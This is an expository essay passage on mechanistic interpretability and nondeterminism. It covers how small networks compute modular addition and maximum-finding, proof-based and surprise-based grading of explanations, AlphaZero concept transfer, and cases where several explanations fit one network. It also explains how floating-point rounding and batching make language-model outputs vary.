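| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Score for k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

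One frequency would be enough in principle, but the right answer would win by only a small margin. With 113 numbers, the right answer would score 1 and some wrong answer would always score 0.998. Different wrong answers score high at different frequencies, so adding up the scores from several frequencies widens the gap. Nanda's network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Five frequencies were enough to describe the network's activity. This is surprising because a fit with waves alone would prove little, since any list of 113 numbers can be written as a sum of waves with up to 56 frequencies. The researchers confirmed the finding by removing parts of the network's activity and output scores. Keeping only the parts of the output scores that belong to the five frequencies cut the loss by 70% from the full network's 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, whereas removing any one of the five raised it considerably.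 They also picked out ten directions in the MLP's activity, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Keeping only those ten halved the loss, while keeping everything else raised it to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that comes from treating all 113 answers as equally likely. If the network worked in some other way and the circle were only a convenient description, deleting the rest should have raised the loss.

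They also report that a weighted sum of five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. This is weaker evidence for their algorithm than it looks, because *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the algorithm's formulas also account for 81% of the variation in scores generated by a different algorithm for the same task.

### Why the accuracy jumped

The network soon gave correct answers for all the pairs it trained on, but it did badly on new pairs until it had been through the training data about 10,000 times. Its accuracy on them then climbed to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement known as grokking. To anyone who watched only the test results, the ability would have seemed to appear without warning.

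Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they could check how much of it earlier versions of the network contained. They removed the five key frequencies and measured the loss on the training pairs. This should barely affect a network that has memorised its answers, because memorised answers are spread over many frequencies, but a network that uses the circle should do much worse.

For the first 1,400 passes the network was memorising. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes its ordinary training and test losses stayed flat, but removing the key frequencies did more and more damage, so the circular method was already taking over. The jump came only between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, when the memorised answers disappeared. The researchers attribute this to weight decay, a part of the training procedure that keeps pulling all weights towards zero. The circular method survives because it needs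 smaller weights than memorisation does. Without weight decay or something similar, these networks never grokked.

Barez and colleagues describe a later theory that treats grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient general one. It predicted two effects that experiments then confirmed. In "ungrokking", a network loses its general method when trained further on too few examples, and in "semi-grokking" it reaches only part of the usual accuracy on new cases. These predictions are better evidence for the theory than the original fit, because they could easily have been wrong. In 2023, however, nobody could predict when the jump would come, and the measurements required a finished network to analyse.

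Nanda and colleagues said they had fully reverse-engineered the algorithm, but other researchers found more to explain. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that researchers studying a related network had checked what its MLP does only by trying every input. It explains the MLP's computation as a form of numerical integration, which approximates the area under a curve by adding up many thin strips. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) offers a theory of how training produces the waves in a two-layer network.

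### Turning an explanation into a proof

Researchers can easily think they understand a network when they don't. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested understanding by whether it shortens a proof that the network works. They trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average.

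The networks give more attention to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. Given 10, 20, 30 and 31, a typical network therefore puts about 77% of its attention on 31, about 23% on 30 and almost none on the others, and outputs 31. The copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only if all four numbers are that small, which happens in about one in 7,000 sequences.

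One can prove how accurate a network is without knowing any of this, by running it on all 64⁴ sequences (about 17 million), but an explanation makes it possible to check fewer cases. Attention passes on a weighted average of what the network would copy from each number. So if the network is right on every sequence made from the largest number, the last number and one other, it must also be right on sequences that mix several others. This leaves roughly 64³ combinations to check. The researchers reduced this to about 64² by also using the fact that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size. They had to assume the worst possible value for anything their explanation left out.

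| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Check combinations of two | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without separating averages from small variations | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times less work than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. Reducing the work further weakens the guarantee much more. The proofs in the last two rows take the same amount of work, but their guarantees differ because one uses the explanation more carefully. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee also tended to be better for networks that fitted the simplified account of attention more closely. Researchers can therefore use guarantees to grade explanations, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this for any causal account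 of a network's workings, however it was found.

### What the proofs left over

In these networks, the tendency to attend to larger numbers is about 620 times stronger than the next pattern in the same part of the network, so an account that mentions only this tendency is nearly right. But that part is the product of several tables of weights. When Gross and colleagues simplified each table separately and assumed that the small errors combined in the worst way, the guarantee became useless. The real errors did not combine that way. A hundred errors of +1 or −1 can add up to 100, but if their signs are unrelated, the total is usually around 10.

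Gross and colleagues call the leftover errors "structureless noise" and suspect that in many cases no short description people could understand will explain why these errors don't build up. ARC, which funded their work, draws a more general lesson in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. A proof has to allow for every way the parts might interact, and it is very hard to prove that things are unrelated, as with the digits of π. ARC would rather assume there is no structure until someone points it out, and make a best guess on that basis. Its estimate for the same kind of network came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did, but one overlooked pattern can make such an estimate wrong.

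ARC measures explanations by how much surprise they leave. Its example is a circuit of simple logic gates with eight inputs, each true or false, whose output is always true. With no explanation, the output in each of the 256 possible cases could be true or false, which makes 256 bits of surprise. A partial explanation is that the last gate is an OR, which outputs true three-quarters of the time on random inputs. Stating this takes 1 bit, because the gate could have been an AND, and leaves 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 106 bits of surprise, for a total of about 107. A fuller explanation is that the bottom half of the circuit is the exact negation of the top half, so the output is "something or its opposite" and has to be true. Describing that pattern takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise.

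If nobody can get the total below that of a plain list of answers, the list is a good enough explanation by this standard. The totals depend on what one counts as random. ARC treated AND and OR gates as equally likely, and someone who expected mostly OR gates would get different totals.

Some of the leftover in Gross's networks looks unexplained. The researchers could not shorten the part of the proof about copying, partly, they think, because they don't understand how the weights do the copying. But there may be nothing more to explain about the small errors. It could be a full explanation, though not a proof, to say that they don't matter because they are unrelated and mostly cancel. Each error might have no explanation simpler than the weights that produce it. That would be a case of limit (c), since anyone could still calculate the total error by multiplying the tables together, which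 takes very little time in a network this small.

Nobody can be sure the errors have no pattern, though. In the case of multiplication, apparent disorder in a network turned out to be order.

### Learning chess ideas from AlphaZero

These studies covered tasks that people already understood, addition and picking the largest of four numbers. Explaining concepts that no human has is a harder test, and a strong chess program is a good place to look for them. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that much of what its network represents matches human chess concepts, although it had never seen a human game. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched the network for concepts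 that don't match.

AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. The researchers compared the network's activity z⁺ along the continuation it preferred with its activity z⁻ along one it rejected. They then searched for a direction v, involving as few units as possible, such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. Such a direction stands for something that the better plan has more of. They kept a direction only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn the idea from example positions, a test that eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. Of those that remained they dropped another 27.1%, because AlphaZero's games did not account for them consistently better than human games did.

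Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part in a three-stage study. They solved chess puzzles that illustrated three or four of the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were, and a solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
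| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they improved from 25% to 47%. In one puzzle, a grandmaster chose the natural move of bringing a bishop to a central square. AlphaZero first uses the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakens Black's king, then retreats it to the same square. Some moves later, the weakness makes it worth giving up the queen. The grandmaster's score on this concept rose from zero out of four to two out of four.

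Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and a stronger claim would be hard to support. It had no comparison group, so the second set of puzzles may simply have been easier, or seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have encouraged the players to look for strange moves in general. Results improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and the paper gives a standard error of 0.12. That seems too small, because these results imply a standard error across concepts of at least 0.3, which makes the gain far less certain.

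If the gain is real, it counts against the idea that anything a machine knows and we don't must be closed to us, as McGinn thinks the link between brain and experience is. But the study could not have found a closed concept, because the researchers kept only ideas that another learner could pick up from examples. An idea that humans can't grasp might have been among the many they threw away. The lack of improvement on five concepts doesn't show that those are closed either, because four puzzles are too few to tell.

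It is also unclear what the grandmasters understood. Schut and colleagues admit that it may not be obvious what the puzzles for one concept have in common. The players seem to have learned to find some of the moves without anyone being able to state the idea behind them. That may be enough to win games, but it does not explain why AlphaZero plays as it does.

### From small networks to large ones

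Each success shows that one behaviour of one network, or of one family of similar networks, can be explained. It also shows that a network can seem inexplicable and still have a short explanation, so a large model's seeming inexplicable is poor evidence that it has no short explanation. Concluding that large models can be explained too requires further assumptions.

The universality hypothesis holds that similar features and circuits recur across models and tasks. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, say that, if true, it may let researchers apply what they learn from toy models to the largest ones. The evidence is mixed. Gross's 151 networks all worked the same way, but small changes to how a network is trained can give it a different algorithm for modular addition.

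Large models could be explicable even if the hypothesis is false, as long as they consist mostly of parts with short explanations of some kind. The parts must also not interact so much that small errors in explaining each one overwhelm the explanation of the whole model. Gross and colleagues could not rule out such interactions even within a single layer. People also have to find these explanations, and Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual effort to explain one circuit. They note that larger models have more and bigger circuits and perform harder tasks. Researchers also chose their tasks partly because they were simple and exact, unlike giving good legal advice.

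In *Automation Without Understanding*, an essay urging the United States to fund mathematics, Park (2026) argues that people could decode the addition network "only because the researchers could recognize Fourier structure when they saw it" (Fourier analysis breaks patterns into waves). If so, success with addition is little evidence that people can explain networks whose methods use mathematics that nobody has invented.

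Park does not test this claim, but work on modular multiplication comes close to doing so. Networks can learn modular multiplication just as they learn addition, but when researchers applied the same wave analysis, the networks seemed to use all the frequencies at once, which looked like a different and much less intelligible method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that the researchers had been using the wrong waves. When p is prime, every number from 1 to p − 1 is a power of some fixed number, up to multiples of p, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. With p = 7, 3 is 3¹ and 6 is 3³ (27 has remainder 6 when divided by 7), so 3 × 6 is 3⁴, or 81, which has remainder 4. When the numbers are arranged by exponent instead of by size, only a few frequencies matter, and the network turns out to be adding exponents on a circle, the same method it uses for addition.

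This supports Park up to a point. The researchers were experts in Fourier analysis and still saw no clear pattern until someone tried the right version of it. But the network didn't change in the meantime, so they had been missing an idea. The deletions, rather than the recognition of a familiar pattern, settled whether the addition network used that pattern, and they could have shown that it didn't. The investigation also began with something much simpler than Fourier analysis. Tom Lieberum, one of Nanda's co-authors, noticed that the network's activity repeated at regular intervals, which anyone can see on a graph.

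If the mathematics needed to explain a network doesn't exist yet, people may fail to explain it for a long time, as physicists did with Balmer's formula. This would still be an epistemic limit. It would be a limit of skill if someone eventually invents the mathematics, and a limit of human minds if no one ever could. Park must be hoping that someone can, since training more mathematicians to read these systems would do little good if the mathematics were beyond them.

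## When several different explanations fit the same network

The modular addition network had one explanation that survived its tests. For other networks, several explanations pass the same kinds of test but disagree about how the network works. A question is identifiable if the evidence, by some stated standard, allows only one answer. Which algorithm a network runs may not be identifiable. If no possible evidence could settle the question, there may be no single algorithm the network runs. That would be limit (d3), no fact of the matter, and it would not require any extra causes.

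### Two readings of exclusive or

Exclusive or can be written as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a". The two formulas always give the same answer but reach it by different steps. Following the first means checking whether at least one input is on and whether both are, while following the second means checking whether a is on alone and whether b is on alone.

The small exclusive-or network from the first section fits only the first formula. Its hidden units have the values 1 and 0 whichever input is on, so nobody could tell from them whether a is on alone. But we can write down a slightly larger network that fits both. Let m be max(0, a + b − 1), which is 1 only when both inputs are on. The next layer has two units,

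u = max(0, 2a + b − 2m)

v = max(0, 1 + b − 2m)

and the output is y = (u + v − 1)/2.

| a | b | u | v | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

To read these units as true or false, we have to choose a cutoff above which a unit counts as on. With a cutoff of 0.5, u is on when at least one input is on, and v is on unless both inputs are. The output is 1 when u and v are both on, which is "a or b, but not both". With a cutoff of 1.5, u is on for a without b, and v is on for b without a. The output is 1 when either unit is on, which is the second formula.

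Both readings predict the correct output for all four inputs. A stricter test is to copy one unit's value from a run on a different input and see how the output changes. Since u and v can each be 0, 1 or 2, there are nine combinations. The readings agree on six of them. In those cases, the network's output is 0 or less when they predict 0, and 1 or more when they predict 1. The readings disagree on the other three, where u and v are both 1 or one is 0 and the other is 2. The output is then exactly 0.5, halfway between the two predictions.

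We chose the weights to make this tie exact, which would rarely happen in training. But a third description does better than both formulas. The network adds u and v, and its output rises by a half each time the sum increases by one. This description is correct for all nine combinations of u and v.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that the team could list every candidate explanation. One network computed exclusive or (XOR) with two hidden layers of three units each. The team tried two strategies that interpretability researchers use on larger models.

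One strategy is to find a circuit first and interpret it afterwards. Méloux and colleagues tested every possible part of the network on its own and found 85 circuits that still gave all the right answers. They then listed every way to interpret each circuit's units as logic gates so that each gate's value followed from the gates before it. They found 45,543 interpretations, an average of about 536 per circuit.

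The other strategy is to start from an algorithm and look for it in the network. The researchers took two algorithms for exclusive or and searched for units that could stand for the intermediate steps of each. A match passed if copying those units' values from another run always changed the output as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 matches that passed, including some for each algorithm.

These totals exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. Two circuits can count as different because one includes a connection that makes no difference to the answer. Many readings also differ only in where the cutoff falls, as in our example. Méloux and colleagues print all 24 readings of one circuit in a second network, where one unit means "not both" if the cutoff is −0.003 and "neither" if it is 0.321.

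Copying values between runs eliminated many more candidates. For the second network, Méloux and colleagues tried 56 formulas for exclusive or, and only four matched perfectly. All four use the same two facts, whether both inputs are on and whether at least one is, so they are different wordings of "a or b, but not both". Two of them differ only as "not both, and at least one" differs from "not (both or neither)". The formulas also matched in more than one place, because the network had a spare unit and copying the value of either of two units had the effect that the algorithm predicted.

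It is hard to predict how many explanations would fit a large model. When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm matches rose from 8 to 3,700. But when they trained a network to compute several logic gates at once, the numbers fell, at least up to four gates. A large language model has far more units than these networks, but it also performs far more tasks. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 perfect circuits in the last few layers of a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, so a more realistic task does not remove the problem.

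### Matching algorithms to untrained networks

The test of copying values between runs belongs to causal abstraction, a theory that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) propose as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. In larger networks, a step of an algorithm rarely corresponds to particular units, so researchers use an alignment map, a reversible rule that describes a layer's activity in new coordinates. They copy the value of one coordinate from another run, convert the result back into ordinary activity and let the network finish. The maps are usually linear, so each coordinate is a weighted sum of the units, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this.

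Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that any network that performs a task matches any algorithm for that task, if there is no limit on how complicated the map between them can be. They assume that the possible inputs can be listed, that no layer loses information about the input, that suitable activity in any layer could produce any output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

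The theorem doesn't apply to the first of our exclusive-or networks because its hidden units lose information about which input was on. When no information is lost, the input can be recovered from a layer's activity. A sufficiently complicated map can then, in effect, run the algorithm itself, computing its answer after a change and selecting activity that makes the network give that answer.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In the task, a sentence introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and then Kristi gives something to someone. The model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate step, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. With a nonlinear map, untrained models of every size matched the algorithm perfectly. These models had random weights and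 could not do the task, so they did not meet the conditions of the theorem.

There are signs that the maps supplied the algorithm instead of finding it. One map did badly when tested on names that were not in its training data. For the largest model, an eight-layer nonlinear map gave an almost perfect match at every stage of the model's training, but a linear map came close only once the model had learned the task.

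Sutter and colleagues say that they lean towards linear maps for this reason, but that they cannot justify the preference formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so they may also have computed part of the answer themselves. There is also good evidence that networks store some information nonlinearly, and a researcher who allowed only linear maps would miss it. The dilemma in the paper's title is that if we restrict the maps, we may overlook how the network really works, and if we don't, every algorithm fits.

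A test that everything passes gives us no information about any particular network, so passing it does not show that an untrained model runs the algorithm for finding "Juana", or that it runs every algorithm.

### Comparing with random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that appeared to respond, because it made so many comparisons that some came out positive by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from neural networks with random weights, for which nearly every popular interpretability method has produced plausible explanations.

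The paper proposes repeating each analysis on B copies of the network with random weights. If the method does at least as well on k of the copies as on the real network, then

p = (1 + k)/(B + 1)

is the p-value, and a small p-value means that the result would be unlikely if the network's training had made no difference. With 100 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01. A nonlinear map that matched every random network perfectly would get a p-value of 1, the worst possible.

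This test changes some familiar conclusions. In the paper, simple classifiers trained on each layer of BERT, an early language model, could tell positive from negative film reviews much better than chance at every layer. But they were not significantly better at any layer than classifiers trained on random copies. For parts of speech, only classifiers trained on the middle layers beat those trained on the random copies. The words themselves carry a lot of information, and random layers preserve much of it even though they don't analyse grammar.

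Other results passed a comparison with copies of the model whose layers were random. In a model with 160 million parameters, the final layers represented the locations of place names significantly better than those of the random copies, though much of the information was already present at the input.

Random copies of a network can expose a method that would find its explanation in any network, but they don't help us choose between two explanations that both fit the real network much better than the copies. In that case, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting every explanation that fits and looking for further experiments that would distinguish them. Its smallest example has two units, A and B, that each copy the input, and an output that is on if either unit is. Deleting either unit alone leaves the output correct, so three circuits reproduce the network's behaviour: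 A alone, B alone, and both together.

Suppose the input is 0 and we force A to be 1. The output becomes 1, whereas a circuit with only B would output 0. Forcing B to be 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way. Only the circuit with both units remains, although the deletions had made all three explanations look equally good.

### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong and colleagues found that some small transformers learned to do modular addition by the method described in the previous section, which the paper calls the clock, while others learned a different method, which it calls the pizza. Both methods place the numbers on a circle.

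A pizza network takes the point midway between the two numbers. If their angles are A and B, this point is

cos((A − B)/2) × (cos((A + B)/2), sin((A + B)/2)).

All pairs of numbers with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the circle's centre, so the line gives the sum. But the midpoint moves closer to the centre as the two numbers get further apart, and near the centre it is hard to tell which line it is on.

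On a 12-hour clock face, 3 + 5 and 1 + 7 both make 8. The numbers 3 and 5 are 60° apart, so their midpoint is 87% of the way from the centre to the edge. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line through it. A network that used only this circle and the pizza method would answer 3 + 5 with fairly high confidence but couldn't distinguish between the possible answers to 1 + 7. With the clock method, its confidence would be the same for both. Real pizza networks use several frequencies, so a pair that is opposite on one circle is not opposite on the others.

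Zhong and colleagues could therefore measure how strongly a network's scores depended on the difference between the two numbers, and they found a much stronger dependence in the pizza networks. An overall fit might not have revealed this, because the clock's formulas can account for most of the variation in another algorithm's scores. Networks with ordinary attention tended to learn the clock, while those forced to give both numbers equal attention learned the pizza. Some networks ran more than one method in parallel.

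So "which algorithm does this network run?" can be an ordinary scientific question that people can answer. It was easier to answer here because the two algorithms predicted different scores even in normal use, whereas the rival readings of our exclusive-or network predict different results only when someone interferes with it.

### Does a rock run every program?

Philosophers debated a more extreme version of this problem long before anyone tried to interpret language models. Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary physical object runs every program of a certain simple kind. John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same structure as the program.

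Putnam's argument is easy to reproduce with a rock and a program that switches between two states, on and off. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so its states at four successive moments, r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄, are all different. If we define "on" as being in r₁ or r₃, and "off" as being in r₂ or r₄, then the rock went on, off, on, off, just as the program does. With other definitions, the same four moments would fit any other program of this kind.

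Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that a program determines both what happens and what would have happened if the state or the input had been different. Putnam's definitions cover only the states that the rock actually went through. Chalmers found that requiring a physical system to match the program in those other cases too was not quite enough, because a rock with a clock and a dial attached could still do so for many simple programs. He therefore added that a program's state usually has several parts, and that each must correspond to a separate part of the physical system.

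This deals with the rock, but only partly with the newer results. When researchers copy a value from one run into another, they test what the network would have done if an intermediate step had come out differently. The matches that Méloux and Sutter found had passed many such tests, so we can't dismiss them as we can Putnam's definitions.

Chalmers's second requirement seems more promising against Sutter's maps, since each of their coordinates may depend on every unit in a layer. But the circles in the addition network are also spread over many units, and there is strong evidence that the network uses them. If we count a direction in a layer's activity as a part, we need a reason to exclude the curved coordinates of a nonlinear map. The requirement also doesn't rule out the matches that Méloux and colleagues found, because each step in those already has its own unit.

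We could also require harder tests. Sutter's theorem covers only values that some input could have produced, and a match might fail if researchers set the activity to a value that no input produces. Our exclusive-or network shows that even values from ordinary runs can count against an explanation, since neither formula predicts an output of 0.5. Harder tests would rule out many algorithms, but they might not leave exactly one. Chalmers accepted that a system can run more than one program at once and denied only that it runs every program.

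### What a tie could mean

If two explanations still fit after all the tests that anyone has tried, there are four ways to understand the situation:

| View of the tie | Is there a fact about which algorithm the network runs? | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|
| More evidence will break it | Yes | Epistemic |
| The simpler explanation wins | Yes, if simplicity is a sign of truth | Epistemic, or none if simplicity is only a convenience |
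| Both explanations are correct | Yes, it runs both | None |
| Neither is correct and nothing could decide | No | Metaphysical |

The first view has the best record. The circuits with A alone and B alone looked as good as the full circuit until someone forced a unit to be on, and a suitable measurement distinguished the clock from the pizza. A comment on the forum post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* shows why no finite list of successes guarantees the next one. For any explanation that fits a model on n inputs, one can construct another model that behaves identically on those inputs but does not fit the explanation on the next one. That is a reason to keep testing, but for a small enough network we can run out of relevant tests, as we did with our nine combinations.

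Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, develop the second view. They want explanations to be compositional, meaning that one can describe each part of a model separately and combine the descriptions into an account of the whole. Like ARC in its surprise accounting, they count both the bits in an explanation and the bits of correction it needs to match the model's behaviour. They first decide how accurate an explanation must be, then prefer the shortest one that meets that standard. The description of each part must also be detailed enough for someone to reconstruct roughly what that part does.

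This is a sensible response to Sutter's result. To reconstruct the layers of an untrained Pythia model, someone would need the nonlinear map as well as the statement that the model checks who the giver is. An explanation that included the whole map would no longer be short.

Simplicity is less helpful when candidates are equally simple. The circuits with A alone and B alone are mirror images, so any standard that treats the two units alike must rank them equally. If we required only the right outputs, a simplicity standard would also rank both above the correct answer, which has two units instead of one. Méloux and colleagues likewise found that simplicity could not single out one explanation in their experiments.

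Gauderis and colleagues also accept that the length of an explanation depends on the interpreter's goals, prior knowledge and abilities. A mathematician who can say "Fourier transform" needs fewer words to explain the addition network than someone who has to define the term first. Two interpreters might therefore prefer different explanations of the same network. If shorter explanations are more likely to be true, at least one interpreter is mistaken, and the limit is epistemic. If people prefer shorter explanations only because they are easier to use, neither interpreter is mistaken and they don't disagree about the network.

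The third view is right in some cases. "Not both, and at least one" and "not (both or neither)" are the same claim in different words. A network with two working pathways uses both of them, and some of the networks trained on modular addition ran several methods side by side. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Physicists use whichever is more convenient. Nobody has failed to find anything out in these cases, because the question "which one?" wrongly assumes that there can be only one.

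The remaining view is that there is no fact about which explanation is correct. Our exclusive-or network may be a small example. Each formula is right about every input and about six of the nine combinations, and each is equally far from the truth about the other three, so nothing inside the network favours one over the other. They can't both be correct, because they contradict each other about those three. Something outside the network might decide between them. If an engineer had designed the network from a diagram of the first formula, we might say that it runs the first formula, much as history may help to settle what a network's words refer to. The limit would then be (d2), facts that depend on more than the weights. If the weights came from a random number generator, there would be no such history.

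Even so, the missing fact is only which of two true-or-false formulas describes a network whose units are not really true or false. Asking for it is a little like asking whether someone of medium height is tall or short. A more precise description, that the output depends on the total of u and v, leaves nothing out. The demon would find this description at once, and could work out the result of any change to the network without choosing between the formulas.

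None of these studies found the more serious case, in which two substantially different accounts of a trained network give the same predictions for every possible intervention and no better account replaces them both. However, the studies tested only limited interventions on limited networks. In a large model, people may have to stop testing long before only one account is left.

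## Whether anything besides the computation affects the output

If a network had strongly emergent powers, its outputs would sometimes differ from what its arithmetic gives. A chatbot asked the same question twice will usually give two different answers, although its weights have not changed. This variation would be evidence of an extra cause, limit (d1), only if some of it remained after we had accounted for every ordinary factor that varies between runs.

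### Random choices and rounding

Most of the variation is deliberate. The model gives each possible token a score z, and the system picks a token with a probability proportional to e^(z/T), where T is the temperature, a setting the operator chooses. If there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the system picks the first 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the token with the highest score.

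These choices usually depend on a pseudo-random number generator, a formula whose results only look random. A toy version multiplies a number by 5, adds 3 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 16. Starting from 7, it always gives 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5 and so on. If a system uses a physical source of randomness instead, the operator can record the numbers and reuse them.

Even at a temperature of zero, when chance plays no part in choosing tokens, commercial language models often give different answers to the same question. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company published in September 2025, traces the differences to rounding. A computer stores most numbers with a limited number of significant digits, about 16 in one common format. In that format,

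(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

Near 10²⁰, the numbers the computer can store are 16,384 apart, so in the first line it rounds 0.1 + 10²⁰ back to 10²⁰ and loses the 0.1. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel before the computer adds the 0.1. The effect also occurs with less extreme numbers. The company took eight numbers that should add up to exactly zero, added them in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of zero.

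A forward pass involves many long sums, so its result depends slightly on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got exactly the same result every time. People often blame changes in the order of additions on these processors, because they do many calculations at once and may finish them in an unpredictable order. But the lab points out that a typical forward pass contains no operation whose result depends on which part of the processor finishes first.

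The order of addition changes because of other users. A server handles several people's requests in a batch, and its software divides up the sums according to the batch's size. For example, it might add 1,000 terms in a single sequence when the batch is large, but in four groups of 250 when the batch is small and parts of the processor would otherwise be idle. Another user's request can therefore change the last digits of the scores computed for your request, although no information passes between the two.

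### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large language model, 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. Each answer was 1,000 tokens long. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then differed on where Feynman was born, with 992 continuing "Queens, New York" and eight "New York City". Rounding can change which token the model chooses only when the two leading tokens have almost equal scores. But once one token differs, the model is continuing a different text, so further differences follow.

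The company then rewrote the operations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the size of the batch. For example, it divided certain long sums into groups of a fixed size, such as 256 terms, and let the number of groups vary. All 1,000 answers were then identical. Some variation should have remained if something other than rounding had also been changing the model's words, so the result is good evidence that rounding caused the variation, although it comes from one prompt and one model.

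Fixing the order slows the model down, so operators usually don't do it. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the usual software and 42 seconds with the best reproducible version. Less than two weeks later, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) described a version of the same approach for SGLang, a widely used program for running language models.

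The number and type of processors also affect the output, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The effect is strongest in models that reason at length before they answer, where a small early difference can lead to a different line of reasoning and change the model's accuracy. Repeating a run exactly therefore requires the same hardware and software as well as the same weights, input and random numbers. Faulty hardware can also change an output, but another machine of the same type is unlikely to repeat the error.

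### A single bit in training

Small differences have even larger effects during training. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a 14-layer network to sort small pictures into ten classes. They then trained it again with everything the same except one initial weight, which they changed by the smallest amount the computer could store (for example, from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313).

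The two networks' accuracy differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the training data, 2.33 points after two and 10.42 after three. The researchers repeated the experiment 100 times, changing a different weight each time. On average, two of the finished networks disagreed on about 10.6% of the test pictures, compared with 10.7% for networks that had started with completely different random weights. Havlík cites this result when he stresses how sensitive networks are to their initial weights.

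It also explains why rounding matters so much in training. A standard software library adds numbers in a varying order to save time, and in one test this changed the output of a single operation by 0.003%. That change was enough to make the trained networks differ as much as if they had started from entirely different weights.

These differences grow like errors in the logistic map, where a tiny error soon ruins a forecast even though chance plays no part. The experiment relies on determinism, so it is not evidence of indeterminism. Summers and Dinneen could attribute the difference to one bit only because they had switched off every other source of variation, so that training would give the same network each time unless the bit was changed. Havlík also calls the indeterminism of neural networks "only apparent" and compares their sensitivity to that of the weather.

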